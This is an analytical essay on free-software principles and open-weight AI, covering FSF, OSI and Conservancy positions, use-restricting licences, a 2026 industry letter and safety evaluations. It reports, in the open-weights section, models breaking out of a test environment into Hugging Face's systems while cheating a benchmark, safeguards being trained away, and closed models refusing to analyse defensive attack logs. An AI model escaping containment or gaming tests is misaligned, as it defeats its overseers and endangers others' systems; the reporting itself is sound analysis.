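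In Williams and Stallman's book, Stallman made the same point, calling it "Negotiation 101". He argued that people who are desperate for an agreement get a bad deal, so they must be prepared to say no. Williams records that at the 1999 LinuxWorld convention, Stallman told other developers that they had already shown how much they could do and didn't need to change their goals to win companies' help. He said the companies could make offers and the developers could accept them. He distinguished one step towards a goal, which another can follow, from "a half measure that means you don't ever take another step".

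It is hard to know at the time which of the two you are taking. Perens, for example, had expected "open source" to be a first step. But saying no can alienate people. At a conference in 1998, Stallman called John Ousterhout, who had created the free programming language Tcl, a "parasite" because Ousterhout's new company planned to sell a closed version of Tcl and contribute only the minimum to the free one. The audience hissed. Stallman later said that he had only a few sentences to raise the issue and needed strong words to make people remember it.

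### Open source DRM and the TiVo

Stallman describes two cases in which ethical and practical reasons lead to different choices. These cases make it harder to accept Raymond's view that the two groups differed over tactics, which is easy to believe when both kinds of reasons support using the same programs.

One is digital rights management (DRM), software that limits what people can do with films, music or books, for instance by preventing copying. Stallman calls it digital restrictions management. Sun Microsystems, a computer maker, started a DRM project called DReaM and promised to share all of it under an OSI-approved licence, according to Converge Digest's *Sun Unveils Open Media Commons*. Raymond's theory predicts that publishing the code would let outsiders find faults and make the program more reliable. Stallman agrees that it might, but objects that when a program's purpose is to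 restrict its user, greater reliability makes the restrictions harder to escape.

DRM also can't work if users can change it, because they would remove the restrictions. Boing Boing's *How Sun's "open DRM" dooms them and all they touch* (2006) complained that Sun's program had to run as signed code on special hardware, so people could read but not alter it. "Our goal is not served by having a free program that implements DRM," Stallman said in The Register's *Lessig, Stallman on 'Open Source' DRM* (2006).

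But people who agreed about the ethics of DRM still disagreed about what to do. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who sat on the FSF's own board, had publicly applauded Sun's project. *On DRM* (Coleman, 2006) reproduced his statement, which accepted that DRM was already everywhere and welcomed a version that would support "fair use", the copying that American law allows without permission. Susan Landau, writing for the project in a post that Creative Commons quoted, acknowledged an "inherent contradiction" in a DRM system that did this. After the criticism, Lessig explained that everyone shared the goal of "No DRM", as coriordan, a contributor to Linux.com, reported. He and Stallman disagreed about whether to improve a bad system in the meantime.

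Stallman concludes that lasting freedom depends on talking about freedom. One objection is that copyleft already binds companies that care nothing for freedom, so perhaps the FSF could rely on its licences instead. Stallman's other case, a television recorder called the TiVo that ran GNU/Linux, is relevant to this objection.

People who bought a TiVo received the source code, as the GPL required. They could change it, compile it and install the result, but then the machine would not run at all, as Stallman explains in the GNU Project's *Opposing Digital Rights Mismanagement*. Devices of this kind check each program for a digital signature that only the manufacturer can produce, and reject changed programs because they lack it. The FSF calls this tivoization. It reasons that the source code is free software but the program inside the machine is not, because the owner can't replace it with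 a modified version that works.

Someone who values open source for better code has lost little here, because the manufacturer has published its changes and other developers can use them elsewhere. But to someone who thinks people should control their own machines, the manufacturer has complied with the licence's terms while defeating its purpose. The FSF wrote version 3 of the GPL to prohibit this, and could do so only because people there had noticed the gap and cared about it.

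Linux stayed on version 2 of the GPL. Orlowski's *If Linus snubs new GPL, is that it for 'open source'?* quotes Torvalds's view that software developers do not "have the moral right to enforce our rules on hardware manufacturers". Stallman says many Android products now contain versions of Linux that their owners can't usefully change. The licence failed to protect these users because the developers who chose it did not share his reasons, which supports his conclusion. But Stallman had by then been explaining those reasons for more than twenty years without convincing Torvalds, the best-known free software developer.

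## What free software groups say open weights leave out

In 2023 someone on a GNU Project mailing list asked whether the FSF would consider the models inside chatbots "just data" or something more like a compiled program. Stallman replied that the exact classification wasn't crucial. He tentatively concluded that developers ought to release a model under a free licence because it helps control how the system behaves. In every case he had heard of, the developer either kept the model on a server or published it under a licence that limited freedom 0.

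Weights under Apache 2.0, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, would meet that condition. The FSF has since asked for much more. In October 2024 it set up a working group and published a preliminary statement, which FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* quotes at length. The FSF will call a machine learning application free only if users have the four freedoms over all its training data and the scripts that process the data, as well as over the software. (It says "machine learning" because it doesn't think these systems have any intelligence.)

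### Why the FSF asks for training data

In their FOSDEM talk *FSF's criteria for free machine learning applications* (2025), Zoë Kooyman, executive director of the Free Software Foundation (FSF), and Krzysztof Siewicz, its licensing manager, argued that users need a model's training data as well as its weights. Suppose an employer sorts job applications with a model that has learned to mark down people from one part of town. The employer can fine-tune the model with the weights alone, but the speakers said that, as far as they knew, further training can't remove a bias that a model has already learned. They concluded that users must be able to retrain the model from scratch, which requires the data.

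The speakers were not sure of this technical claim and later listed it among their open questions. If fine-tuning can remove the bias, the employer has less need for the data, though the data would still help show where the bias came from. Another difficulty is that few users could afford to retrain a model as large as Olmo 3. The speakers answered that machine learning includes many smaller systems, whose data is easier to publish and work with. They did not want to lower a standard meant to last forty years because of how companies build large language models today.

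Some training data should stay private whatever the standard. The FSF's 2024 statement said that a model trained on medical records would be nonfree, but that using it could be "ethically excusable" for a job vital to society, such as diagnosing disease. The software parts would still have to be free, and users would have to get the application in a form they can reasonably train further or retrain. At FOSDEM an audience member raised a harder case, a system that detects images of child sexual abuse, whose training data nobody should publish. The speakers said they were asking themselves whether a nonfree system might be justifiable there, and gave no answer. They still refused to call anything "almost free", because a strict rule might push developers to find ways of protecting privacy that they wouldn't need to look for if an exception were easy to get.

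The FSF therefore judges whether an application is free separately from whether using it can be excused. It would still call a model nonfree even if a patient's privacy excused its use.

Kooyman and Siewicz set no deadline for the final criteria, but said the work wouldn't take years. The FSF does not seem to have published them. In June 2026, *Ensuring freedom, one blob at a time* (Kooyman, 2026) still linked to the preliminary statement.

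The FSF also does not seem to have commented on the open-weights letter of July 2026, although the letter on Microsoft's website begins with a version of the FSF's own history. The signatories credit "early open-source software pioneers" of the 1980s with challenging the belief that software would advance only under companies' tight control. Stallman's complaint in that decade was about users' freedom, whether or not software advanced. The letter is a small example of what he feared when he called "free software" and "open source" rival names, because it describes the movement's achievements under a different name and with a different purpose.

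### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) released its Open Source AI Definition in the same month as the FSF's preliminary statement. The definition requires the weights and the complete code used to train and run the system, but not the training data. Developers must instead provide "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. They must describe all the data, including any they can't share, and explain how they obtained, selected, labelled and filtered it. They must also list the public data and the data available from third parties, and say where to get each, even if there is a fee.

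A hospital that trained a model on its patients' scans could meet this rule by describing the scans and publishing everything else, but the model would be nonfree under the FSF's rule.

Critics attacked the definition at once. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted by FOSS Force, called it "terrible" because it allows secret training data, which he regards as the source code of a neural network. Perens would apply the original Open Source Definition to training data too. Bradley Kuhn objected that OSI did not require reproducibility. According to the Free Software Foundation's *Free Software Supporter* (2024), which summarises his article, OSI saw no point in a definition that no existing system could meet. The developers of Olmo 3 have since published all their training data, so some systems could have met a stricter definition by now. But publishing web text is easier than securing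 the four freedoms for every page of it.

On OSI's forum, in a discussion titled *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a critic pointed out that OSI had always recommended open source as a way to collaborate. Much of the work on a model goes into collecting and selecting data, and outsiders can't collaborate on data they can't see. This practical argument for the FSF's stricter rule doesn't depend on caring about users' rights.

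A reply in OSI's defence said that OSI and the FSF agreed on the main point, that training data is not source code in the usual sense. That seems right. Kooyman and Siewicz's slides, *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, also say that the non-software parts of a system have no equivalent of source code. The reply then argued that the phrase "ethically excusable" put the FSF in much the same grey area as OSI. This went too far, because although both organisations might let a doctor use the hospital's model, only OSI would give it the label its developers want.

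Even the looser rule of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) excludes most models with downloadable weights, because their developers don't publish the training code. OSI still defends these models. When the American government was considering restricting Chinese open-weight models in July 2026, OSI's *Openness Made All of This Possible* opposed the restrictions, mainly on the grounds that they would harm startups and American competitiveness. Near the end, it mentioned the freedoms in OSI's definition, but it did not say that many of the models at issue fail to meet that definition.

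### The request to Anthropic

The FSF had a chance to put its demands to a leading AI company when authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for downloading books from pirate libraries. The FSF holds the copyright to *Free as in Freedom*, the biography of Stallman, which was in Anthropic's training data, and it received a notice about the proposed settlement. According to Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money*, the court had ruled that training on the books was fair use but had not decided whether downloading them was legal.

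In March 2026 the FSF urged Anthropic and similar developers to give every user the complete training inputs, the model, the training settings and the source code. Slashdot's headline, *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*, overstates what the FSF said. The FSF described itself as a small organisation that had to pick its battles, and said that if it took part in a copyright lawsuit and found that Anthropic had violated its licence, it would "request user freedom as compensation".

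The fair use ruling gives the FSF little legal leverage, since the book's licence can't forbid what copyright law already allows. The request would also be hard to carry out in full, because the training inputs include other people's books, which Anthropic has no obvious right to give to every user under any licence. The speakers at FOSDEM had compared this kind of problem to a "trapped" program, one that is free itself but depends on something that isn't.

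The request is still clear as a statement of principle, and it goes much further than the open-weights letter. A company that published only its weights would have done part of what the FSF asks. The request, as Slashdot quotes it, also has no exception for models that might be dangerous if misused.

### The Conservancy's ideal and its advice

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects and enforces copyleft licences, convened a committee on AI programming assistants in 2022, after Microsoft's GitHub announced one called Copilot. *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024) describes the committee's ideal assistant. Its software, weights and training data would all be public under free licences, and it would help users attach the right licence to the code it wrote. No available system came close to this ideal.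 The committee chose to describe an ideal rather than a minimum standard because companies tend to treat a minimum as permission for whatever they already sell.

One part of the ideal fits badly with freedom 0. The committee hoped people would use the assistant only to write free software, "never for proprietary software", but did not propose this as a licence term. If a licence did require it, the assistant would no longer be free software by the FSF's definition.

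By 2026 many programmers were using closed assistants, some because their employers had ordered them to. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *LLM-Backed Generative AI Recommendations Published By SFC* (2026) contains fourteen recommendations. The Conservancy asks projects to support people who refuse these tools, and asks people who use them to check the results carefully and disclose which system they used. It also accepts closed tools as "an appropriate strategic compromise" when they can massively speed up work on free software. It still calls writing a closed program anti-social, but argues that using one is a tactical decision that depends on the facts, and that free software developers have made such decisions for nearly fifty years.

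The Linux developers reasoned similarly when they adopted BitKeeper, but the Software Freedom Conservancy keeps criticizing the tools it permits. Some supporters thought this position was too weak. One critic on its social media page wrote that generative AI moves "the means of production from devs to model owners", and that this undermines free software more than any earlier corporate attack. If the critic is right, the Conservancy's comparison with earlier closed tools fails, because programmers who used a closed text editor did not come to depend on its owner for the programming itself.

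### The case for "Responsible AI" licences

The FSF disagrees with OSI about what developers should have to publish. It also disagrees with people who publish models under licences that forbid some uses. The best-known of these licences are the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). In 2022, BigScience, a research collaboration on language models, and the Responsible AI initiative produced a version for models, Open RAIL-M.

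The slides for the Critical Science Reading Group's *Responsible AI licenses (RAIL)* (2025) give a typical reason for using these licences. In their example, a university laboratory has a model that proposes new medicines, but someone could misuse it to design biochemical weapons. The laboratory wants other scientists to test its work, and a journal may insist on publication. Releasing the model under Apache 2.0 would permit every use, while keeping it private would deprive honest researchers of a useful tool. RAIL lets anyone have the model but withholds permission for a list of harmful uses. SonarSource explains that people who fine-tune the model or pass it on must also pass on the restrictions. Copyleft uses the same mechanism to pass on freedoms.

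One objection to licences of this kind is that people can ignore them. Mitchell, in *Ethical Licenses Talking Points*, replies that people can ignore the GPL too, and that many companies and programmers obey licences without a lawsuit. He answers "That's the point" to the complaint that ethical terms will reduce the number of users, because the licence has failed if unethical users adopt the software anyway.

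The case for restricting use through a licence is strongest when the use is harmful, legal and attractive to an organisation with a legal department. For example, an insurer might want to use a model to guess which customers are ill, in a country where no law forbids it. A licence term that prohibited this could lead the insurer's lawyers to block it years before the legislature passed a law. But breaching copyright is unlikely to worry someone who plans to make a weapon.

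Mitchell's comparison with the GPL also has a weakness, because misuse of a model can be harder to detect than a GPL violation. Companies usually break the GPL by distributing a program without its source code, so people outside the company have the evidence. An insurer can run a model in-house, and its customers may never find out. The Turing Way's *'Ethical Source'* adds that no court has decided how to enforce such licences, and that someone might use them to sue a well-meaning organisation over its paperwork. The burden could therefore fall mostly on people who try to comply. Even Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, wondered whether the licence's drafters meant to pursue abusers or mostly to express concern.

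### The FSF's reasons for rejecting them

The Free Software Foundation (FSF) rejected RAIL licences in April 2026, in a post by its licensing manager. According to the index page of *FSF blogs*, the conclusion was that any licence that denies users their freedom is "by definition nonfree and unethical". RAIL licences are nonfree by definition because they limit freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose. Calling them unethical requires the further claim that a nonfree licence always wrongs its users, which people who write RAIL licences don't accept.

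The post, quoted in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, also objects that RAIL does not require developers to supply the training inputs, settings, model or source code that users need to control their computing, so a company can call itself responsible and still have power over its users. This is a fair complaint about the name, but it isn't an argument against use restrictions. Apache 2.0 does not require those things either, and the FSF accepts it as a free licence. A licence could also require all of them and still ban surveillance.

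Stallman's older essay, *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, makes better arguments, beginning with enforcement. A licence that banned fraud would add nothing where fraud is already a crime. A ban on torture would fail because states torture people, and a developer would have to ask the state's own courts to enforce the licence. The second point applies well to RAIL, whose website gives surveillance and crime prediction as examples of forbidden uses, since governments do a great deal of both.

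He then argues that restrictions would multiply. People disagree about ethics, and Stallman himself would not want a licence against experiments on animals or military use. If every developer added a favourite ban, users would have to check hundreds of components before starting a job. With invented numbers, suppose a system has 200 components and each has an independent 1% chance of forbidding what you want to do. The chance that all of them allow it is

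$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

so seven jobs out of eight would break somebody's rule. Stallman expects that most people would then go back to closed software.

This problem is serious for an operating system but smaller for models. A person who runs a single model has only one licence to read and, using the same invented numbers, would face a 1% risk. Standard licences also reduce the variety of restrictions, since a hundred models under identical terms all have the same ones. The problem would grow if people combined many models from developers with different rules.

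Stallman's last argument would apply even if the restrictions worked perfectly. He compares a program to a pen. People may use a pen to write terrible things, such as an order to torture a prisoner, but the company that sold it should not have the power to control what they write. A developer who disapproves of some activity can decline to write features for it, but Stallman thinks the program's use is otherwise a matter for users and the law.

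Some critics reply that the GPL is also full of restrictions, so the FSF objects only to restrictions based on other people's ethics. DeVault answers in *Copyleft licenses are not "restrictive"* that copyleft imposes obligations on people who distribute a program but doesn't limit what anyone uses it for, even a nuclear weapons programme. The distinction is real, but it doesn't show that a limit on use is always wrong.

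### When the person harmed is not the user

Copyleft stops your neighbour from denying others the freedom to share your code but, as mjg59 (2019) points out, it doesn't stop your neighbour from using the code to take away other fundamental freedoms.

The four freedoms belong to a program's users, who may not be the people it affects. *Your digital life isn't yours* (Self, 2025), an article written for the FSF, asks who is accountable when a biased algorithm denies someone housing, and presents free software as the way to regain control. In this example, however, the landlord is the one using the algorithm. If it were free software, the landlord could run, study and change it, but the rejected tenant would have no right even to see the landlord's version unless the landlord handed over a copy.

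Kuhn and Stallman's own distinction between freedom and power adds to the difficulty. By their test, the landlord's decision is an exercise of power because it affects tenants more than the landlord, yet freedom 0 protects the landlord's use as fully as a student's.

Stallman answers by separating the licence from the law. When he says that freedom 0 "must be complete", he means only that the terms of distribution must not limit use. A free licence does not protect anyone from prosecution, and he thinks the law against fraud is right. So he can consistently hold that the landlord does wrong, and that a law should forbid it, without giving the program's developer the power to decide. Critics miss this when they take freedom 0 to mean that every use is acceptable.

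| Measure | Position of Stallman or the FSF |
|---|---|
| A licence term that forbids a harmful use | Opposed |
| A law against the harmful act, whatever tool people use | Compatible with freedom 0 |
| A developer's decision to leave out a harmful function | Accepted |
| A developer's decision to keep a program entirely private | Accepted |
| A law against publishing a dangerous model | Not covered by the argument about freedom 0 |

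The last row matters most for the debate about open weights. A law against making biological weapons applies only after somebody has tried to make one. Punishment after the event is enough for most crimes, and the pen comparison assumes crimes of that sort. If a single misuse could kill thousands of people, punishment would come too late, but so would enforcing a licence term, because that also depends on a court acting after the event. The possibility of catastrophe is therefore a poor argument for RAIL and a better one for restricting publication, which Stallman's essay about licences doesn't address.

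Stallman's other views allow the developer of a dangerous model either to publish it with all four freedoms or to use it privately. He objects to the developer running the model on a server and letting the public send it requests. Yet this arrangement is the one that lets a developer watch for misuse and cut off a customer.

The FSF's position on medical data shows that it can consider people other than the user. Patients never run the diagnostic model, but their privacy can be a valid reason to withhold the training data. Someone could similarly argue that the possible victims of a weapon are a valid reason to withhold the weights. The FSF hasn't made that argument, and its conditions for medical models would conflict with it, because users must still receive the application in a form they can retrain. The FSF joined a US government consortium on AI safety in October 2024, but promised to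 press there for conclusions that "respect and prioritize individual user freedom".

In *The Case for Contextual Copyleft* (2025), Shanklin, Hine and colleagues propose a licence that would extend copyleft from free code to the AI models trained on it. They accept that open source AI carries a greater risk of direct misuse than ordinary software, but they leave that risk to regulation instead of listing forbidden uses in the licence. The licence therefore keeps freedom 0, the freedom to run the program for any purpose. They say the benefits outweigh the risks only if the regulation is robust.

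## The commercial and national case for open weights

The free software groups want more than weights, but in July 2026 a much larger group of companies was trying to make sure that developers could keep publishing weights at all. The American government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and on 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 others published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a three-page letter to policymakers. Shepard (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3 a week before the letter. Moonshot said this open-weight model rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. The letter does not mention Moonshot or China.

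### Five arguments

The signatories first argue that a startup, university or public agency can build on a downloaded model without training its own or "paying frontier-model prices for every task". It can save the most powerful models for the problems that need them and use cheaper ones for everything else.

The savings could be large. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) cites figures from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which put open models at 20% of AI usage (counted in tokens) but only 4% of revenue. The revenue from an average open-model token, as a fraction of the revenue from a closed one, is therefore

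$$\frac{4/20}{96/80} = \frac{1}{6}$$

Part of this gap probably exists because people give closed models the harder, more expensive work. But if a company really can get routine work done at a sixth of the price, and 90% of its work is routine, its bill falls to $0.9 \times \frac{1}{6} + 0.1 = 0.25$, a quarter of what it would pay to use a closed model for everything.

The second argument is that open weights increase competition. A closed model has one seller, or a few partners who sell it on agreed terms. Any hosting company can run downloaded weights if the licence allows it, so the hosts have to compete on price and service. A closed supplier also can't raise its prices much for work that an open model does equally well. The signatories expect this competition to spread to chips, cloud services and applications, and to stop the gains from AI from being concentrated in "a few hands".

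Competition among products built on open weights may not spread to the models themselves. According to the Open Source Initiative, about 200 of the two million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, account for nearly half of all downloads. Hundreds of competing products can depend on decisions that the same few developers made during training.

Third, open weights give customers control. This argument is strongest for a customer that has put years of work into a model. If an insurer fine-tunes a closed model on a decade of claims and the supplier withdraws the model, the insurer loses its adapted version and has to start again with another. With open weights, the insurer could keep its version and move it to a different cloud provider. This control may matter more with time because, according to O'Reilly's *Why Open Source Matters for AI*, each new version of the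 leading closed models puts more of the product's behaviour into the weights, where nobody outside the company can see or edit it.

The fourth argument is that attackers use advanced AI, so the people defending a network need models of similar ability. An incident that month is an example, though the signatories don't mention it. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems through a previously unknown flaw, while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Commercial closed models refused to analyse the attack logs on security grounds, so Hugging Face used open models on its own machines.

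This is good evidence that a defender sometimes needs a model whose refusals it can control, but weaker evidence for letting everyone download one, since closed developers could exempt verified defenders from the usual refusals. They would have to grant these exemptions in advance, though, and include small organisations that nobody expects to be attacked.

The last argument, and the one in the title, is American leadership. The signatories think that a country gains more from getting AI into its factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms than from owning the best model. Foreign developers also need models to build on. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, writes that China is already using open-source AI to spread its technology across global markets. If American companies stopped publishing weights, many foreign developers would presumably choose Chinese weights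 over an American subscription.

But Chinese companies can download American weights too, and the signatories don't discuss how that affects America's lead. Xi Jinping also uses the language of openness. A week before the letter, he called for "a symphony of global cooperation" on AI and criticised countries that overstretch national security (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). An official persuaded by this fifth argument alone would have a reason to support open weights only while they helped America.

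### The concession and the requests

The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". The developer loses control of them on release, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The only misuse they describe is cyberattacks; they don't mention biological weapons. They argue that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders can't detect, and that a wide community of researchers will find and fix weaknesses in open ones. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

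That standard is reasonable for spam or petty fraud, where a regulator can watch what happens and respond. However, it fits badly with the concession. Waiting for harm to be obvious is much riskier if nobody can recall a model the way a manufacturer can recall a dangerous car, and the signatories don't explain why the same standard should apply.

They ask the government for:

- more computing power for startups and researchers
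- investment in shared datasets, tools and methods of evaluation
- no "premature restrictions" on open models
- attention to the companies that build applications on top of models
- separate treatment of distillation and misappropriation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. The signatories call it a normal technique and want narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying from closed models, instead of broad limits on distillation. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found this position the only surprising part of the letter. Distillation is commercially useful because a developer with less computing power can use a stronger model's answers to catch up. The signatories' position on it is also about as close as they come to defending what people may do with a product they have paid for.

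The word "premature" leaves room for later restrictions, but the letter doesn't specify what evidence would justify them. It also doesn't commit anyone to publishing a model.

### What the signatories sell

The list doubled to 50 within a day, according to Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry is rallying around open models*, and Willison counted 235 companies by 2 August. Microsoft, which organised the letter, has since closed it with more than 270 signatories. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) sorts the first 25 into chip makers, server vendors, cloud operators, software and security firms, venture funds and a few model developers. Some non-profits, including Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, also signed.

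Most of these companies make their money from products that people use with models, not from selling models. When a product gets cheaper, people usually buy more of whatever they use with it. Raymond's 1998 plan to start with hardware makers relied on similar reasoning, since software was only a cost to them.

Nvidia has a particular reason to favour open weights. Google and Amazon design some of their own AI chips, but as Tom's Hardware explains, downloaded models often run in company data centres and regional clouds, whose owners don't design their own chips and have to buy them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said early in 2026 that open models already produced one in four tokens.

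| Signatories | How cheap open models help them | What openness may cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers (Nvidia, AMD) | More people run models, so more people need chips | Weights can also run on a rival's chips |
| Cloud firms (CoreWeave, DigitalOcean) | They can rent out computing for models they didn't pay to develop | Customers can take the same model to another host |
| Application firms (Box, Replit) | They pay less for a major ingredient and can bargain with closed suppliers | Competitors can use the same ingredient |

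A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article suggested that Nvidia could show Huang was sincere by opening its own software so that it ran equally well on Intel's and AMD's chips. That's a fair test, because a company that wants openness in what it buys but not in what it sells is following its interests rather than a principle.

Commercial interests don't explain every signature so easily. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted at the launch that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing, and that these three would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed within days. Google also rents out computing, and OpenAI publishes some open models beside its closed ones, so both had mixed interests in restrictions. Signing also committed them to nothing. Fast Company Middle East doubts that even the investors who signed mean it, since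 two of them, Andreessen Horowitz and Amazon, have invested heavily in closed developers and need customers to pay for access.

Anthropic stayed out and published its own position three days later. It sells closed models, so it also had money at stake. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow. These interests don't make an argument false. The insurer still has a problem with its withdrawn model even if Nvidia profits from the solution. Knowing the interests is more useful for predicting who will still support open weights when doing so stops being profitable.

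### Customers and users

In the letter on Microsoft's website, those who gain control are mostly "customers" and "organizations", and the words "freedom" and "user" never appear. The signatories speak once of giving Americans more control over the technology they rely on, but they use "sovereignty" only for institutions and the country. They describe open-weight models as ones that anyone can download, inspect, modify and run. This omits passing on copies, which is one of the FSF's four freedoms.

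The letter's opening calls the free software campaign of the 1980s by its later name, open source, and also gives it a different opponent. Stallman was fighting companies that kept their code closed. The signatories, many of which are such companies, are worried about the government instead.

Stallman predicted that people who argued only from practical benefits would see nothing wrong with a closed program that worked better. The signatories fit this prediction well. To manage costs, they advise using the cheaper model where it is good enough and the frontier model where it isn't, whoever controls it. Huang, sharing the letter, wrote that "the world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models", but the FSF would reject the claim that the world needs closed ones.

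Still, the letter is poor evidence for the rest of Stallman's theory, which is about what people learn from the words they hear. Nothing suggests that Nvidia or Box once cared about users' rights and stopped caring after years of hearing "open source". The signatories were also addressing officials during a policy fight. Stallman accepted that keeping quiet about freedom can be useful when talking to business, and he might have accepted it when talking to a treasury department too.

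A defender of the letter can also argue that its reasons are partly moral. By Kuhn and Stallman's own test, a developer who can withdraw a model that thousands of hospitals and shops depend on has power over them. The signatories object to that power when they warn against leaving critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". Wanting to be free of it is a moral reason, even if a purchasing manager gives it. A hospital that controls its own model can also protect its patients' records, whether it calls that benefit moral or practical.

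Even so, an organisation's control over its model does not extend to the people it deals with. An insurer with its own weights depends less on its supplier, but this gives its policyholders no more freedom from the insurer. The four freedoms would not help a landlord's tenant either, but they would at least entitle an individual who receives the model to everything the company has. Under the signatories' argument, people gain control mainly as somebody's customers.

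### Three missing names

The FSF, OSI and the Software Freedom Conservancy are not among the signatories, but this does not mean they oppose the letter. The published list doesn't show who was asked, and an organisation may choose not to sign because it disagrees with one paragraph or wants more than the letter requests.

OSI had already opposed the restrictions in July. Its executive director, O'Brien (2026), later told members in *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever* that "openness doesn't check passports". The same newsletter linked to the letter, under news from sponsors. But OSI disagreed with the idea that weights are enough. That month, it argued that people have reason for mistrust when they don't know what a developer withheld or why.

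### Zuckerberg's argument from dispersed power

Four days after the letter, Meta's chief executive made a much more openly moral case. In *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, an essay for the *Wall Street Journal*, Zuckerberg (2026) put the distribution of power first and treated prosperity as one of its results. He wrote that the defining question is not whether superintelligence will exist "but who will have access to it" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, 2026). He called it dangerous to believe that AI is so risky that only an extreme concentration of power is safe. He also wrote that hoping an absolute power will be kind has not worked out well historically (reproduced in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg predicts more jobs and entrepreneurship if superintelligence is widely distributed*).

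Mark Zuckerberg's main example, retold in 新智元's *小扎炮轰AI末日论* (2026), is a superintelligent lawyer. He argued that if only one person had such a lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today. He also argued that no single superintelligence could be good to everybody, because people's values conflict, and that safety has to come from people and institutions checking one another.

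The example works because the two lawyers are equal and each can answer the other. Equal access to a model doesn't guarantee equal lawyers, since someone with more computing power can run more copies for longer. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a longer essay that Zuckerberg dated 10 August, relies on this inequality where it helps the argument, claiming that defenders will be safe partly because they will have more computing power than attackers. It also proposes auctioning extra computing power, which would favour the richer side in a lawsuit.

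Biology is a harder case, because having a model does not stop someone else from using one to make a pathogen. Zuckerberg treated it as an exception. In July he wanted governments and other institutions to coordinate on biological risks. In August he suggested controlling physical materials, speeding up the approval of treatments, and changing the strategy if harmful examples began to appear.

Platformer objected that the August essay turns AI safety into a question of who holds power, when the more basic question is whether anyone can control the systems. Zuckerberg discusses losing control of AI, but his remedy is again to balance many agents with different owners against each other. That helps only if most of those agents do what their owners want, which is the point in question.

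His moral argument also doesn't lead to open weights by itself. As 新智元 noticed, access for everyone is not the same as publishing everything. Meta could give billions of people a free assistant and keep all the weights on its own servers. The August essay mostly promises this, along with a private mode that even Meta can't look into, and says the company will "resume releasing some open source models soon". Users of the assistant would have access to superintelligence, but Meta could still change it or take it away.

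So the people who use moral language aren't necessarily the ones asking for weights. The companies behind the letter talk like customers when they ask the government to protect downloadable models. Zuckerberg talks about liberty and the balance of power, but a service could satisfy his argument without releasing any weights. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) accepts his case for dispersed power, though its headline calls him the last person to trust to deliver it. Anyone who took that case seriously would have to apply it to Meta too, and ask for the weights.

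## The safety arguments for and against publishing weights

Zuckerberg's case for dispersed power is partly about safety, since he warns of what a single owner of superintelligence might do, and the main case against publishing weights is also about safety. Two reports on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, were published a day apart in July 2026 and give evidence for opposite sides. In one, government testers used the model to attack a practice network. In the other, a company that had just been hacked used it to work out what had happened.

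### What a developer loses on release

A developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but can't take them back once they are out. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which has no obvious reason to exaggerate the dangers of open weights. When nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, the asymmetry is a reason to wait, because too long a delay deprives users of a useful model for some months, while a premature release can't be reversed.

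The developer also loses the ability to detect misuse and cut off people who misuse the model, and users can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can remove the safeguards and share the result for others to download. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of models altered in this way.

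How much this matters depends on what an altered model can do. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The tests included 70 short hacking tasks and a set of simulated networks, one of which had about 20 machines and required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it got as far as a closed model that was almost seven months older. In 2025 AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

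Later that month AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the same attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The practice network had no defenders and a deliberate way in, so a well-run company would be harder to attack.

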